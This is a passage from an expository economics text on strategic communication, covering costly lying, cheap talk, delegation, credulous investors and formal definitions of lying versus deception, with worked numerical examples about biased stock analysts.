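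Others would follow. As lower types join, the client pays less for the top claim, and each new member has to stretch further from the truth to make it. The cutoff settles at the type t for whom the gain from joining equals the extra cost:

b² − ((1 − t)/2 − b)² = k[(1 − t)² − (ρ(t) − t)²]

On the left side, b² is the analyst's loss when the client identifies the type, and the other term is the loss when the client pays the average of the pool. The right side is the cost of claiming 1 minus the cost of claiming ρ(t). When b = 0.5, the left side simplifies to (1 − t²)/4. At k = 1, the solution is t = 0.39, where both sides equal 0.21. An analyst at this cutoff can claim 0.79 and get 0.39, or claim 1 and get 0.70.

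No analyst makes a claim between 0.79 and 1. In Kartik's equilibrium, a client who heard 0.9 would pay 0.39, the same as for 0.79, so an analyst who claimed 0.9 would incur a larger lying cost without getting a higher price. The analyst with the best shares truthfully claims 1 but gets a price of only 0.70, because many analysts with worse shares also claim 1. Analysts with types between 0.39 and 0.70 gain because the client can't tell them apart from those with higher types.

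A lower lying cost can leave the client with no information. Suppose everyone claims 1 and the client pays the overall average, 0.5. With b = 0.5, type 0 wants exactly that price, but claiming 1 costs it k. Telling the truth has no lying cost but brings a price of 0, and so a loss of b² = 0.25. At k = 0.25, type 0 is indifferent between the two, and all other types prefer to stay in the pool because their lies are smaller. If k is above 0.25, the lowest types leave the pool. In general, claims in this kind of equilibrium stop conveying information at a bias of k + 1/4, compared with 1/4 when lying is free.

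The following figures, all for b = 0.5, come from the same equations.

| Lying cost k | Types that separate | Claim of type 0.3 | Price after the top claim | Client's average loss | Analyst's average spending on lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk) | none | no fixed meaning | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 0.25 | none | 1 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | below 0.16 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.049 | 0.108 |
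| 1 | below 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.019 | 0.113 |
| 2 | below 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.004 | 0.088 |
| 10 | below 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.00004 | 0.024 |

Raising k from 0 to 0.25 does not help the client, and the analyst bears the cost of lies that change nothing. Above 0.25, every increase helps the client because the cutoff rises and more types separate. The analyst's lying costs keep rising for a while and then fall, since the analyst hardly lies when k is high.

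The analyst's total loss is 0.33 when lying is free, 0.42 at k = 0.25, 0.38 at k = 1 and 0.27 at k = 10. An analyst who could be held to the truth at no cost would lose 0.25. An analyst at k = 1 would therefore be better off if lying were free, and better off still if it were almost impossible.

At high k, most types exaggerate by close to b/k, and the pool is about 1.6 times as wide as that. Both halve when k doubles, as does the cost of a lie of size b/k, which is b²/k. Types are nearly honest at high k in every equilibrium. The client always pays between 0 and 1, which limits what any lie can gain, so a large enough k makes all but the smallest lies unprofitable.

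When the bias is below 1/4, the top claim can convey different meanings depending on its wording. Kartik assumes that there are many equally costly ways of saying "my type is 1", such as calling the shares "excellent" or "truly excellent". Among analysts who make the top claim, the choice of wording is therefore cheap talk, and the Crawford–Sobel logic applies. At b = 0.12 and k = 0.01, every analyst claims to be type 1, but those below 0.26 word the claim differently from those above. The client learns exactly as much as from "low" and "high" in the best cheap-talk equilibrium, although all the claims have the same literal meaning. With a large bias, the wording cannot convey information because every analyst would choose whichever wording brought the higher price.

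### Other equilibria of the same model

The model also has other kinds of equilibria. At b = 0.5 and k = 1, suppose that every analyst claims 0.5, whatever the truth, and that clients believe anyone who claims something else is type 0. An analyst of type 1, who has the best shares, loses 1.25 by claiming 0.5 and 2.25 by telling the truth, so even this analyst claims 0.5. No other type gains by making a different claim either. Clients learn nothing, and half of the analysts claim less than the truth.

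The weak point is the assumption about what clients believe when they hear an unexpected claim. Claiming 0.9 carries no lying cost for type 0.9 and a large one for type 0, so it is odd for a client to attribute the claim to type 0.

Kartik excludes such beliefs with a test called monotonic D1, which Bernheim and Severinov developed in a study of bequests. When the client hears an unexpected claim, the client considers which responses would make each type glad to have made it, and attributes the claim to the type with the widest set of such responses. The test also assumes that higher types never make lower claims, and that a higher claim never brings a lower price.

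In the example, the client would have to pay at least 0.5 for any claim above 0.5, and under the test, the client must attribute all such claims to type 1. Analysts could then get a price of 1 by claiming 0.51, so the equilibrium no longer holds. In every equilibrium that passes the test, low types separate and high types pool at the top, apart from the behaviour of the single type at the cutoff. At least one such equilibrium always passes.

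The argument for the test is that its assumptions fit how people usually treat claims: a better rating should not make shares look worse. But much of the test's power comes from the assumption about prices. Kartik notes that the standard tests, which do without it, have limited power in this model. The test also requires a client who hears an unexpected claim to reason about what every type might have hoped to gain by making it, which is a lot to expect of an ordinary investor.

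The equilibrium's jump at the top is another reason for doubt. At k = 1, the client pays 0.39 for a claim of 0.99 and 0.70 for a claim of 1, so a client who slightly misheard the claim would make a large mistake. Partly to avoid this, Bertomeu considers only equilibria in which similar reports bring similar responses. In that model, senders measure their lies against a private reference point, such as an internal valuation, instead of the true type. Two analysts with equally good shares but different valuations then make different claims, and their claims fill the gap below the top. Some senders can still pool on the top claim. This suggests that the gap comes from assuming that everyone measures lies in the same way, and that the crowding at the top comes from the ceiling.

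In every equilibrium, full separation is impossible and high lying costs make reports nearly honest. The exact cutoffs and the conclusion that nobody understates their type depend on which equilibrium is selected.

### Silence and vague statements

So far the analyst has had to name an exact type, whereas senders in the disclosure models of Grossman and Milgrom can also be silent or vague. To compare his model with theirs, Kartik lets the sender stay silent at no cost and assumes that the sender always wants the receiver to believe his type is the highest. In the example, this means a bias of at least 1.

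The equilibria with a pool at the top survive if the client takes silence to mean type 0. Telling the literal truth, like keeping quiet, has no lying cost, and it never brings a lower price than silence, so the analyst never does better by keeping quiet. Silence also cannot help all types to separate. If an analyst of any type above 0 identified themselves by keeping quiet, all lower types would keep quiet too, since doing so has no lying cost.

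With b = 1, everyone claims the top rating for any k up to 0.75, and the client learns nothing. At k = 4, types below about 0.62 separate. As k grows without limit, the cutoff approaches 1, the exaggeration vanishes, and the client learns everything, as when lying is impossible. The client also treats silence as the worst possible news, as Milgrom's buyer does. As k falls towards zero, the outcome is uninformative, as in cheap talk. But here every analyst claims to have the best shares, whereas cheap-talk theory doesn't predict which words the analyst will use.

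If statements can be vague, the model needs a rule for how big a lie each one is. One rule Kartik suggests is to judge a statement by its most favourable interpretation, the one closest to the truth. If the analyst says that the type is "between 0.3 and 0.6", the statement costs nothing when it is true. When the type is 0.2, it costs as much as claiming exactly 0.3, and when the type is 0.7, it costs as much as claiming exactly 0.6.

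An analyst cannot avoid the lying cost by being vague, because the client responds to a vague statement as if the analyst had named the lowest type in the range. At b = 1 and k = 4, "between 0.3 and 0.6" gets the same price as "0.3", which is about 0.13 after the client's usual markdown. An analyst whose type is in the range does at least as well by stating it exactly, since that also carries no lying cost and brings a price at least as high. An analyst of a lower type does at least as well by claiming exactly 0.3.

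There would also be an equilibrium under a simpler rule, in which the client takes every vague statement to mean type 0. But that belief would make little sense when lying costs are very high, because an analyst of type 0 would never say "between 0.3 and 0.6". Reading the statement as its lowest type, 0.3, avoids this problem. In the limit, as lying costs rise, this reading becomes the scepticism with which Milgrom's buyer treats vague claims.

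As in cheap talk, there is always an equilibrium in which no analyst says anything and the client would ignore any claim. Standard tests of beliefs rule it out for any positive lying cost, because an analyst with good shares can make a high claim more easily than one with bad shares. Kartik's link between the two older theories therefore also depends on which equilibrium the parties play.

### When to listen and when to delegate

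A head office that has to decide how much to invest in a division can ask the division's manager about its prospects or let the manager decide. A manager with a bias of b would choose t + b, so delegation always gives the head office a loss of b². If the head office asks the manager and makes the decision itself, it learns only part of what the manager knows.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared delegation with cheap talk and found that the head office should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to its uncertainty. When all types between 0 and 1 are equally likely, delegation is better whenever cheap talk could convey any information. With a bias of b = 0.12, for example, the head office loses 0.014 by delegating and 0.035 by relying on cheap talk. Delegation remains better until the bias reaches about 0.29, where the loss from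 delegating, b², equals the loss from deciding with no information.

Lying costs can reverse this. The table shows the head office's average loss at b = 0.1.

| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Listen when lying is free | 0.031 |
| Listen when k = 0.1 | 0.013 |
| Delegate | 0.010 |
| Listen when k = 0.25 | 0.0045 |
| Listen when k = 1 | 0.0002 |

Kartik found that listening is better at every bias once k is at least 1/4. When k is 1/4, a lie lowers the manager's payoff a quarter as much as an equally large error in the investment.

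For biases below 3/16, the proof is short. When k is at least 1/4, there is an equilibrium with a single pool, in which the head office responds to the top claim with the pool's midpoint. A manager at the cutoff would not accept a higher lying cost to join the pool if the midpoint were more than 2b above the true type, because that response would be further from the manager's ideal than the response to the true type. The pool is therefore at most 4b wide. The head office makes errors only when the type is in the pool, so its average loss is the cube of the pool's width divided by 12, which is at most 16b³/3. This is less than b² when b is below 3/16. For larger biases, Kartik found the threshold of 1/4 numerically.

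Below the threshold, whether the head office should delegate or listen depends on the bias. At k = 0.1, it should delegate if b is 0.1 but listen if b is 0.02, where it loses 0.00026 by listening and would lose 0.0004 by delegating. Dessein found the opposite pattern, in which closer interests favour delegation. Here, when the bias is very small compared with the lying cost, the pool at the top shrinks in proportion to the bias, so the loss from listening falls with the cube of b, while the loss from delegation falls only with its square.

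The comparison leaves out the manager's losses. At b = 0.1 and k = 0.25, a manager who reports to the head office loses 0.033 on average, more than half of it in lying costs, whereas a manager with full authority loses nothing. The combined loss of the head office and the manager is 0.038 with communication and 0.010 with delegation. A head office that has to compensate the manager for the burden of reporting might therefore still prefer to delegate.

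Kartik also counts communication as better than delegation if at least one of its equilibria is better, but the parties may end up in a worse one. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) makes this point about cheap talk, where the two sides can get stuck in an equilibrium that conveys nothing, while delegation has only one outcome. *Authority and communication in the laboratory* (Lai and Lim, 2012) tested how people choose between delegation and cheap talk. Those in charge almost always kept the decision for themselves, and their advisers told the truth. But the choice was easy, because delegation in that game was worse for both sides than either truthful or uninformative communication.

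Besides listening and delegating, the head office may be able to limit how precise the manager's information is. Ivanov showed in *Informational control and organizational design* that this can work better than delegation, even when interests are close. A manager who knows less has fewer opportunities for small, profitable distortions. But if lying is impossible, the head office wants the manager to know as much as possible, since it will learn everything the manager knows. Kartik left open how high the lying cost has to be before limiting the manager's information stops being worthwhile.

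## Very small lying costs, unlimited claims and credulous receivers

The crowding at the top in Kartik's model disappears when neither types nor claims have an upper limit. In the equilibrium that Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) found for that case, analysts exaggerate more as the lying cost falls, but as long as that cost is positive, the client still learns each analyst's exact type.

The derivation is simplest when types have no lower limit either. The analyst's payoff is the same as before:

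−(a − t − b)² − k(m − t)²

Suppose that the client subtracts b/k from every claim. An analyst who wants the client to infer t + d must then claim t + d + b/k, and the payoff is

−(d − b)² − k(d + b/k)² = −(1 + k)d² − b² − b²/k

The right side is largest at d = 0, so the analyst adds exactly b/k to the truth, and the client is right to subtract it. This is an equilibrium because the terms in bd cancel. Raising the price by a small d gains the analyst 2bd, but increasing the exaggeration from b/k to b/k + d adds 2bd to the lying cost.

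The analyst's lying cost is b²/k, which rises as k falls. With a bias of 0.5 and k = 1, the analyst adds 0.5 to the truth and incurs a lying cost of 0.25. At k = 0.01, the analyst adds 50 and incurs a lying cost of 25. When k is small, the lie must be very large before the added cost of exaggerating slightly more deters the analyst. The client pays the correct price in both cases.

The cost grows without limit only because there is no lowest type. If types start at 0, as house prices do, type 0 tells the truth and exaggeration approaches b/k only for types far above it. The equation that Kartik and colleagues solve for this case implies that the lying cost rises with the type at a rate of 2b minus 2k times the exaggeration. As k approaches zero, the second term vanishes and type t's lying cost approaches 2bt, the amount type t burns in Austen-Smith and Banks's equilibrium. At b = 0.5 and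 k = 0.01, type 0.3 claims about 5.6 at a lying cost of 0.28, so its claim is little more than a way to burn 0.28 in public.

### Whether senders would behave like this

Kartik and colleagues think it is sensible to assume that claims have no upper limit when the speaker is forecasting share prices or assessing students' ability, but not when a military expert is advising on how to divide a fixed budget between the army and the air force. If a limit exists but is very high, only a small fraction of types pool at the top.

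Both sides must also know the size of the markdown, which is a harder requirement. Suppose k is 0.01 and the client subtracts 50, but the analyst expects a markdown of 45. The analyst then adds about 45, and the client's estimate is too low by about 5, ten times the bias. At k = 1, the same proportional misunderstanding causes an error of only 0.025. Full revelation at a tiny lying cost therefore requires both sides to agree very precisely on a convention that has little to do with the literal meaning of the claims.

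The analyst also has to name a number. If silence were allowed and free, everyone would still speak as long as there is a lowest type and the client takes silence to mean type 0. Speaking lowers type t's payoff by less than 2bt, whereas passing for type 0 would lower it by t² + 2bt. Without a lowest type, the equilibrium fails because many analysts would rather stay silent. Whatever price the client pays after silence is some analyst's ideal price, and that analyst can get it with no lying cost by staying silent. Every analyst whose type is within b√(1 + 1/k) of that one would also stay silent. With b = 0.5, this distance is 0.7 at k = 1 and about 5 at k = 0.01.

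An analyst who faces a very small lying cost may prefer, before learning the type, to be unable to communicate, even when there is a lowest type. The same can be true when the analyst signals by burning money.

### How credulous receivers create a lying cost

Even if lying carries no penalty, an analyst may hold back because some clients will believe the lie. Suppose that the analyst advises one client, who is credulous with probability q and otherwise sophisticated. A credulous client pays whatever the analyst claims, m, and a sophisticated one pays a. The analyst's expected payoff is

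−(1 − q)(a − t − b)² − q(m − t − b)²

Dividing by 1 − q does not change which claim is best, and gives

−(a − t − b)² − [q/(1 − q)](m − t − b)²

This is the payoff of an analyst with a lying cost of k = q/(1 − q), except that the cost is lowest when the claim is t + b instead of the truth, t, because the analyst wants a credulous client to overpay by b. The analyst adds b/k to that, which makes the claim t + b/q.

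An analyst who worries that a credulous client will overpay by more than the analyst wants has a reason to restrain their claims. The analyst only needs to believe that the client might be credulous, even if that belief is wrong. Credulous clients do not restrain an analyst who wants the highest possible price.

Kartik and colleagues also consider an analyst who addresses a whole market and cares only about the average price that clients pay. If a share q of the clients is credulous, the analyst claims t + b/q, as with one client. Credulous clients pay that, the others pay t, and the average is t + b, which is what the analyst wants. Unlike in the one-client case, the analyst loses nothing. The table shows both cases for b = 0.5.

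| Credulous share q | Equivalent k | Exaggeration | Analyst's loss with one client | Analyst's loss with a whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/10 | 0.11 | 5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1/100 | 0.01 | 50 | 24.75 | 0 |

### Protecting naive investors

In these equilibria, sophisticated clients pay the right price and credulous ones overpay by b/q. As evidence that real investors differ in this way, Kartik and colleagues cite Malmendier and Shanthikumar's work on how different investors respond to the same recommendation.

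The difference matters for rules, known as Chinese walls, that require banks to separate their research from their underwriting. If all clients were sophisticated, a bank would want to separate the two voluntarily, because bias would only make its analysts less informative. With credulous investors in the market, the analyst gets the ideal average price however large the bias is, so the bank has no reason to reduce it. A legal requirement would then protect credulous investors without harming sophisticated ones, who can decode the claims. The argument is weaker when an analyst advises one client at a time, because the analyst's loss then grows with the bias and the bank would gain by reducing it.

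Teaching some clients to be sceptical makes those who remain credulous overpay by more, because the average overpayment across the whole market is always b. Suppose 50 of 100 clients are credulous and b = 0.5, so that each of the 50 overpays by 1. If a campaign educates 40 of them, those 40 stop overpaying, but the other 10 now overpay by 5 each. Measured by squared errors, the clients' total loss rises from 50 to 250.

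Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, found that educating clients can also make analysts reveal less when claims have an upper limit. In their equilibrium, low types exaggerate by b/q, the bias divided by the share of credulous clients, and reveal themselves, while high types pool near the top. On a scale from 0 to 10 with b = 0.5, types below 8.8 reveal themselves if half of the clients are credulous, but only types below 8.2 do so if 30% are. This drop in the credulous share hurts both the clients who remain credulous and those who were already sophisticated, although those who become sophisticated gain. Reducing the bias, by contrast, lets more types reveal themselves.

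Clients are better off if all of them are credulous than if none are, unless the analyst's bias is large. An analyst who knows that every client will believe any claim on the scale names his or her own ideal price. This amounts to delegation with a cap, and it benefits the clients as in Dessein's comparison of delegation with cheap talk.

These results depend on odd assumptions about what clients believe when they hear an unexpected claim. In Ottaviani and Squintani's equilibrium, a client who hears an unexpectedly low claim infers the highest type, and one who hears an unexpected claim near the top infers the lowest. The case against education is stronger when claims are unlimited and there is no lowest type, because no claim is then unexpected and the equilibrium requires no such assumptions.

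### Which cheap-talk equilibria survive a small lying cost

If both types and claims lie between 0 and 1, exaggeration cannot grow without limit as k falls, and the outcome approaches a cheap-talk equilibrium. Cheap talk usually has several equilibria, and in applications economists have often used the one with the most intervals, because both sides prefer it before the sender learns the type. That is a weak reason to expect it, since the sender sometimes prefers another equilibrium after learning the type.

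Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) proposed a test called "no incentive to separate" in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*. An equilibrium passes if the lowest type likes its outcome at least as much as the one it would get if the receiver knew its type. Even when the sender is biased upwards, a low type may want to prove its type, because pooling with much higher types can bring an action far above its own ideal. At b = 0.12, babbling fails the test because it brings an action of 0.5, and type 0, whose ideal is 0.12, would rather be known and get 0. The equilibrium with two intervals passes because type 0 gets 0.13, which it prefers to 0.

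In the standard example, where all types between 0 and 1 are equally likely, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes. With N intervals, the lowest has length L = [1 − 2bN(N − 1)]/N, and the receiver's response to the lowest message is L/2. Type 0 is content if L/2 is no more than 2b, because the response is then within b of its ideal. This holds exactly when 2bN(N + 1) is at least 1, which is also when N + 1 intervals do not fit. The test is less decisive for other distributions. With three equally likely types at 0, 1/2 and 1 and a bias below 1/4, it rules out babbling but allows both full honesty and an equilibrium in which only the lowest type reveals itself.

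Chen and colleagues proved that small lying costs lead to the same selection. They consider equilibria in which higher types never make lower claims and higher claims never bring lower responses. As the lying cost vanishes, any limit of such equilibria passes their test. Babbling at b = 0.12 illustrates why. Suppose that all analysts make the same claim and the client pays 0.5. If the claim is above 0, an analyst of type 0 can tell the truth instead. This avoids the lying cost and brings a price between 0 and 0.5, which suits type 0 at least as well as 0.5. The common claim must therefore be 0. But then an analyst of type 1 can tell the truth, which avoids the lying cost and brings a price of at least 0.5. Babbling therefore fails at any positive lying cost.

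The same selection follows if a few senders always tell the truth, a few receivers believe everything, and both groups become vanishingly rare. Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, found that in the limit, messages convey as much information as in the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium, but senders use only the highest messages. Sophisticated receivers may respond to a higher claim with a more moderate action, because the claim can deserve less trust if more of the senders who make it are strategic rather than honest.

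The selection depends on the assumption that higher types make higher claims. Ottaviani and Squintani showed that the outcome of every cheap-talk equilibrium can survive a few credulous receivers if sophisticated receivers interpret unexpected claims perversely. To sustain babbling, for example, all analysts could claim 0.5, and a sophisticated client who heard 0.4 would have to infer that the shares were worth more than 0.5. Chen and colleagues do not know whether equilibria that violate their monotonicity assumptions could also fail their test as lying costs vanish. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same selection without lying costs but also requires monotonic strategies. Under a regularity condition, a single equilibrium survives when players repeatedly discard dominated strategies, and players who keep adjusting to each other's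 behaviour also reach it.

### Reports tied to a standard that only the sender sees

In Bertomeu's model, analysts measure their lies against a private standard, such as the bank's own valuation. That standard may be inaccurate, in which case an analyst who sticks to it passes on its errors.

Suppose that types follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and that the analyst's valuation is the true type plus an independent normal error, also with variance 1. The analyst pays k times the squared distance between the report and the valuation, and reports have no limits. In the equilibrium that Bertomeu derives, each extra unit in the report raises the price by α, where α is the positive solution of

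α² + (2k − 1)α − k = 0

The client's average loss is k(1 − α)/(k + α²), and the analyst exaggerates by αb/k on average. For b = 0.5, these formulas give:

| Cost k of departing from the valuation | Client's average loss | Average exaggeration | Analyst's average reporting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.276 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 49.5 | 24.5 |

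Stricter enforcement makes the client worse off here. If the penalty for departing from the valuation is large, the analyst reports something close to it, errors included. With a small penalty, the analyst corrects most of the errors and adds a large constant, which the client subtracts. The client would therefore want k as low as possible but above zero, because at zero nothing ties the report to the valuation and the game is cheap talk again. The analyst agrees with the client about k only when the bias is small, because with a large bias a low k makes the analyst's lying costs too high.

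Bertomeu finds the same jump at zero for more general payoffs when types are bounded above and below but reports are unbounded. The analyst's average cost then stays finite as k approaches zero. If types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it approaches b in the payoff units used here, which is the average of the 2bt that each type incurs when clients know the standard against which the analyst measures lies. A model by Bertomeu and Cheynel has a similar limit. However, the general proof that the client learns almost everything assumes that the client's responses converge to those of a fully informed client as k falls, which is close to assuming the conclusion. A weaker result holds without this assumption. If the standard rises with the type, the client's gain from listening does not shrink to zero as k does.

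A standard that carries no information can still help the client. If higher types gain more from a higher price, they depart further from the same arbitrary number, and the client can learn from the size of the departure. In the example with normal distributions, this works only if k times the variance of the standard equals the variance of the types, and in that case the analyst would prefer to convey nothing.

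Analysts often give both a label, such as "buy" or "hold", and a price target. Bertomeu treats the label as cheap talk and compares giving the label alone, the number alone, and both. When k is fixed and the bias is small enough, both sides do best with the label alone and worst with the number alone. Cheap-talk intervals become very narrow as the bias shrinks, so a label leaves little doubt about the type. The number alone still passes on some of the errors in the valuation, even when the two sides want the same thing.

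Adding the number to the label slightly harms the client when the bias is small. The client learns little from the number within a narrow interval, but the number makes the higher of two neighbouring labels more attractive to an analyst on the boundary between them. The intervals have to widen to keep that analyst indifferent, and this loses more information than the number adds. In Bertomeu's numerical example, the difference is about a hundredth of the client's loss. The comparison assumes that the analyst chooses the label before seeing the exact valuation.

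With a larger bias, the labels are coarse enough for the number to be useful. At b = 0.5 and k = 1, with the same normal distributions as in the table, only two labels are in use, and the analyst and the client both do better with the label and the number than with either alone.

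## Penalising false statements or penalising false beliefs

In Bertomeu's model, an analyst who departs from a faulty valuation counts as lying, yet the client ends up better informed. That analyst would break a rule against false statements but not a rule against misleading clients. The inflated ratings in Kartik's model would also break only the first rule, because they are false but don't mislead clients who know that analysts inflate them.

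### What counts as a lie and what counts as deception

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) separates lying from deception. A message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes the true type, true if its meaning includes that type, and the whole truth if it names only that type. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends only on the words and on what the speaker believes.

Many philosophers add that a liar must intend to deceive, but Sobel does not require this. He cites a 1981 study in which Linda Coleman and Paul Kay asked people to judge eight stories. The four that they most often called lies were those in which the speaker believed the statement was false.

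Deception depends on what the receiver comes to believe. Write μ(m) for the receiver's beliefs after message m. When the true type is t, m is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message n, after which the receiver would have thought t possible, such that

μ(m) = p·μ(n) + (1 − p)·ρ

Here p is less than 1, and ρ is a belief that assigns the truth probability zero. So m leaves the receiver with the beliefs that n would have produced, mixed with ρ. This compares m with what the sender could have said instead, without reference to the receiver's prior beliefs.

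Both lies and true statements may or may not deceive. Two equilibria described earlier together include all four combinations. In the first, shares are equally likely to be worth 100 or 60, and the analyst says "buy" for all the shares worth 100 and half of those worth 60. In the second, Kartik's equilibrium at b = 0.5 and k = 1, everyone exaggerates.

| Message and truth | Literally | What the client believes | Deceptive? |
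|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy", shares worth 60 | a lie | probably worth 100 | yes, since "hold" would have revealed the truth |
| "0.67", type 0.3 | a lie | type 0.3 | no |
| "0.3", type 0.3 | true | type 0.07 or so | yes, since "0.67" would have revealed the truth |
| "Hold", shares worth 60 | true | worth 60 | no |

The second case is often called puffery. An energy-drink slogan that promises wings is literally false but fools nobody. Sobel (2023) notes in *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* that Red Bull still settled a lawsuit over the lack of evidence that its drink gives wings figuratively.

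In the third case, the analyst misleads the client by speaking honestly when everyone else exaggerates. A more familiar way to mislead with true statements is to report only some of the facts. Kellogg advertised that children who ate its Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast, and it had a study to cite. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, argued that the claim was misleading though not literally false, because half the children in the study had shown no improvement.

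### When deception occurs and whom it harms

Deception is possible only if the receiver takes the sender's message into account but cannot infer the sender's type exactly. If the receiver ignores the sender, no message makes the receiver's beliefs worse than another would. If every type of sender reveals itself, as in Spence's job market or Kartik's model without a ceiling, the receiver's beliefs are exactly right. Sobel also shows that, with finitely many messages, the sender can always avoid deceiving the receiver.

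Between those extremes, senders can deceive receivers who make no mistakes in reasoning. The client who pays 87 after "buy" has reasoned correctly, but is still deceived whenever the shares are worth 60. An analyst can also deceive clients by withholding poor accounts, knowing they will suspect there may be no accounts. This is deception by Sobel's definition because publishing the accounts would have told clients the truth.

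Sobel calls a message damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision. When there are more than two types, a message can be deceptive or damaging without being both. Suppose shares are worth 60, 80 or 100, and the truth is 80. One rating would leave the client 60% sure of 80 and 40% sure of 100. A second rating would leave 40% on 80 and 30% on each of the others. The second rating is deceptive because it lowers the odds of the truth against both alternatives. But a client who pays the expected worth pays 88 after the first rating and 80 after the second, because the second rating's errors on either side of the truth cancel out.

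The definition fits a receiver for whom each type has one right action and all others are worthless, such as someone choosing which of several products will work with a machine. Such a receiver never does better after a deceptive message than after the more accurate alternative. To ensure that a message is bad for every kind of receiver, Sobel uses a stricter condition, which he calls strong deception. The more accurate alternative must raise the probability of the true type without changing the relative odds of the false ones. Few messages meet this condition when there are three or more types. When there are only two, every deceptive message does, so saying "buy" for shares worth 60 harms any client whose decision it changes.

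Sobel's 2023 talk extends this into a family of definitions, each matched to a kind of decision. If a buyer is only deciding whether to buy, only the probability that the product is worth having matters. A buyer choosing which product to buy needs the original definition, and one deciding how much to buy needs another that accounts for the order of the types. A regulator would therefore have to know what consumers are deciding before it could say whether an advertisement had deceived them.

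Harm can also occur without deception. In the Crawford–Sobel model with b = 0.12, a sender of type 0.3 says "high" and the receiver chooses 0.63, which is 0.33 too high. If the sender had said "low", the receiver would have chosen 0.13, only 0.17 too low. Saying "high" therefore harms the receiver, but it is not deceptive, because "low" would have ruled out the true type. On average, the receiver still does better by listening to the sender than by ignoring them.

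This example shows a weakness in the definition, which treats every wrong belief as equally wrong. A receiver who is sure of 0.26 when the truth is 0.3 counts as no better informed than one who is sure of 0.9. Sobel suggests that definitions using the distance between types could fix this. He acknowledges that his basic definition may classify too many messages as deceptive for most sets of types.

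Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, argue that deception should be measured against what the receiver expects rather than against the truth. If clients know that analysts rate half of all bad shares "buy", they allow for it, so an analyst who keeps to that practice deceives nobody. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, raises the same puzzle about a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. Once the prey has adapted and no longer takes the signal as evidence that the sender is a mate rather than a predator, it is unclear whether the predator is still deceiving anyone.

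It is odd to accuse an analyst of misleading clients who understand the analyst's habits perfectly, so the objection is persuasive about blame. It is weaker about harm, because the client who paid 87 for shares worth 60 would have paid 60 if the analyst had chosen the other word. The choice between the two standards also changes the effect of a large penalty.

### Costs measured against what the receiver expects

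In Eilat and Neeman's model, messages have no literal meaning, so none can be a lie. An equilibrium prescribes a message for each type. If the sender sends a different one, the penalty is α times the distance between the belief it produces and the belief the prescribed message would have produced.

Applied to the Crawford–Sobel model, with the distance taken between average beliefs, the penalty has a simple effect. A sender who should induce action a₁ but induces a higher action a₂ pays α(a₂ − a₁). A sender of type t sticks to the lower message if

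(a₁ + a₂)/2 − t ≥ b − α/2

With cheap talk, the right side would be b, so the deception cost works like a reduction in the bias from b to b − α/2. At b = 0.12 and α = 0.16, the sender communicates as well as a cheap-talk sender with a bias of 0.04. Four messages are possible instead of two, and the receiver's average loss falls from 0.035 to 0.013. Once α reaches 2b, here 0.24, the sender can reveal every type exactly.

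No sender exaggerates or incurs the cost at any value of α. Full honesty is possible here partly because the cost is proportional to the pretence. A proportional lying cost can also produce full honesty, so this result is little evidence on whether to penalise false statements or false beliefs.

The effect of very high costs depends on what they measure. Suppose one company in three is sound, and a client invests only if the company is at least 50% likely to be sound. The analyst gains 1 whenever the client invests. Eilat and Neeman compare three cases, each under the equilibrium that is best for the analyst.

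| Cost of deception | What the analyst does | Analyst's average gain | Client's wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | conveys nothing | 0 | 1/3 |
| Equal to the change in belief | reveals which companies are sound | 1/3 | none |
| Prohibitive | recommends all sound companies and half the others | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the middle case, recommending an unsound company would gain the analyst 1 but also cost 1, because it would raise the client's belief from 0 to 1. In the last case, the analyst has in effect promised to recommend exactly half of the unsound companies, and the client can trust the analyst not to recommend more. A recommended company is then as likely to be sound as not, which is just enough for the client to invest. A finite cost can achieve the same result. If the analyst pays twice the change in belief, recommending one more unsound company again costs 1, because it raises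 the client's belief from 0 to 1/2.

A high enough cost thus gives the sender full commitment, the power to fix a messaging rule in advance and be bound by it. The sender always benefits from a higher cost, because it makes more practices credible. The client in this example, however, makes as many mistakes when deception is prohibitively costly as when it costs nothing.

If the client's beliefs are judged against the truth, recommending half the unsound companies is also deceptive, because the analyst could have revealed that they were unsound. A large enough penalty would end this practice, and the client would make no mistakes. Sobel argues more generally that large penalties for deception can force full revelation, but adds two qualifications. The parties may instead settle on an equilibrium in which nobody listens, so no message can deceive. And if disclosure is expensive, strict rules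 may drive firms out of business and leave both sides worse off.

### Forecasts with the wrong probabilities

A single outcome cannot show that a claim about probability was false. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) studies senders who are penalised when the probabilities they state don't match the actual frequencies over many cases. The property website Redfin defined a "hot home" as one with at least a 70% chance of having an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 homes around Chicago that Redfin labelled hot in March 2018 and found that 53.1% had accepted an offer in time, so the label was miscalibrated. An outsider can make this check without seeing the website's algorithm, and can do the same for any source that states many probabilities, such as a weather forecaster or an AI agent reporting its confidence.

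In their model, each message states a probability distribution over outcomes. The sender's cost is λ times the average distance between the stated distribution and how often each outcome occurs after that message. In their two-outcome example, the sender is a website that earns 1 for each sale. A quarter of products are worth 1 to the buyer and the rest are worth −1, so a buyer will buy if the product is at least 50% likely to be good. If λ is zero, the website sells nothing, because it would recommend every product.

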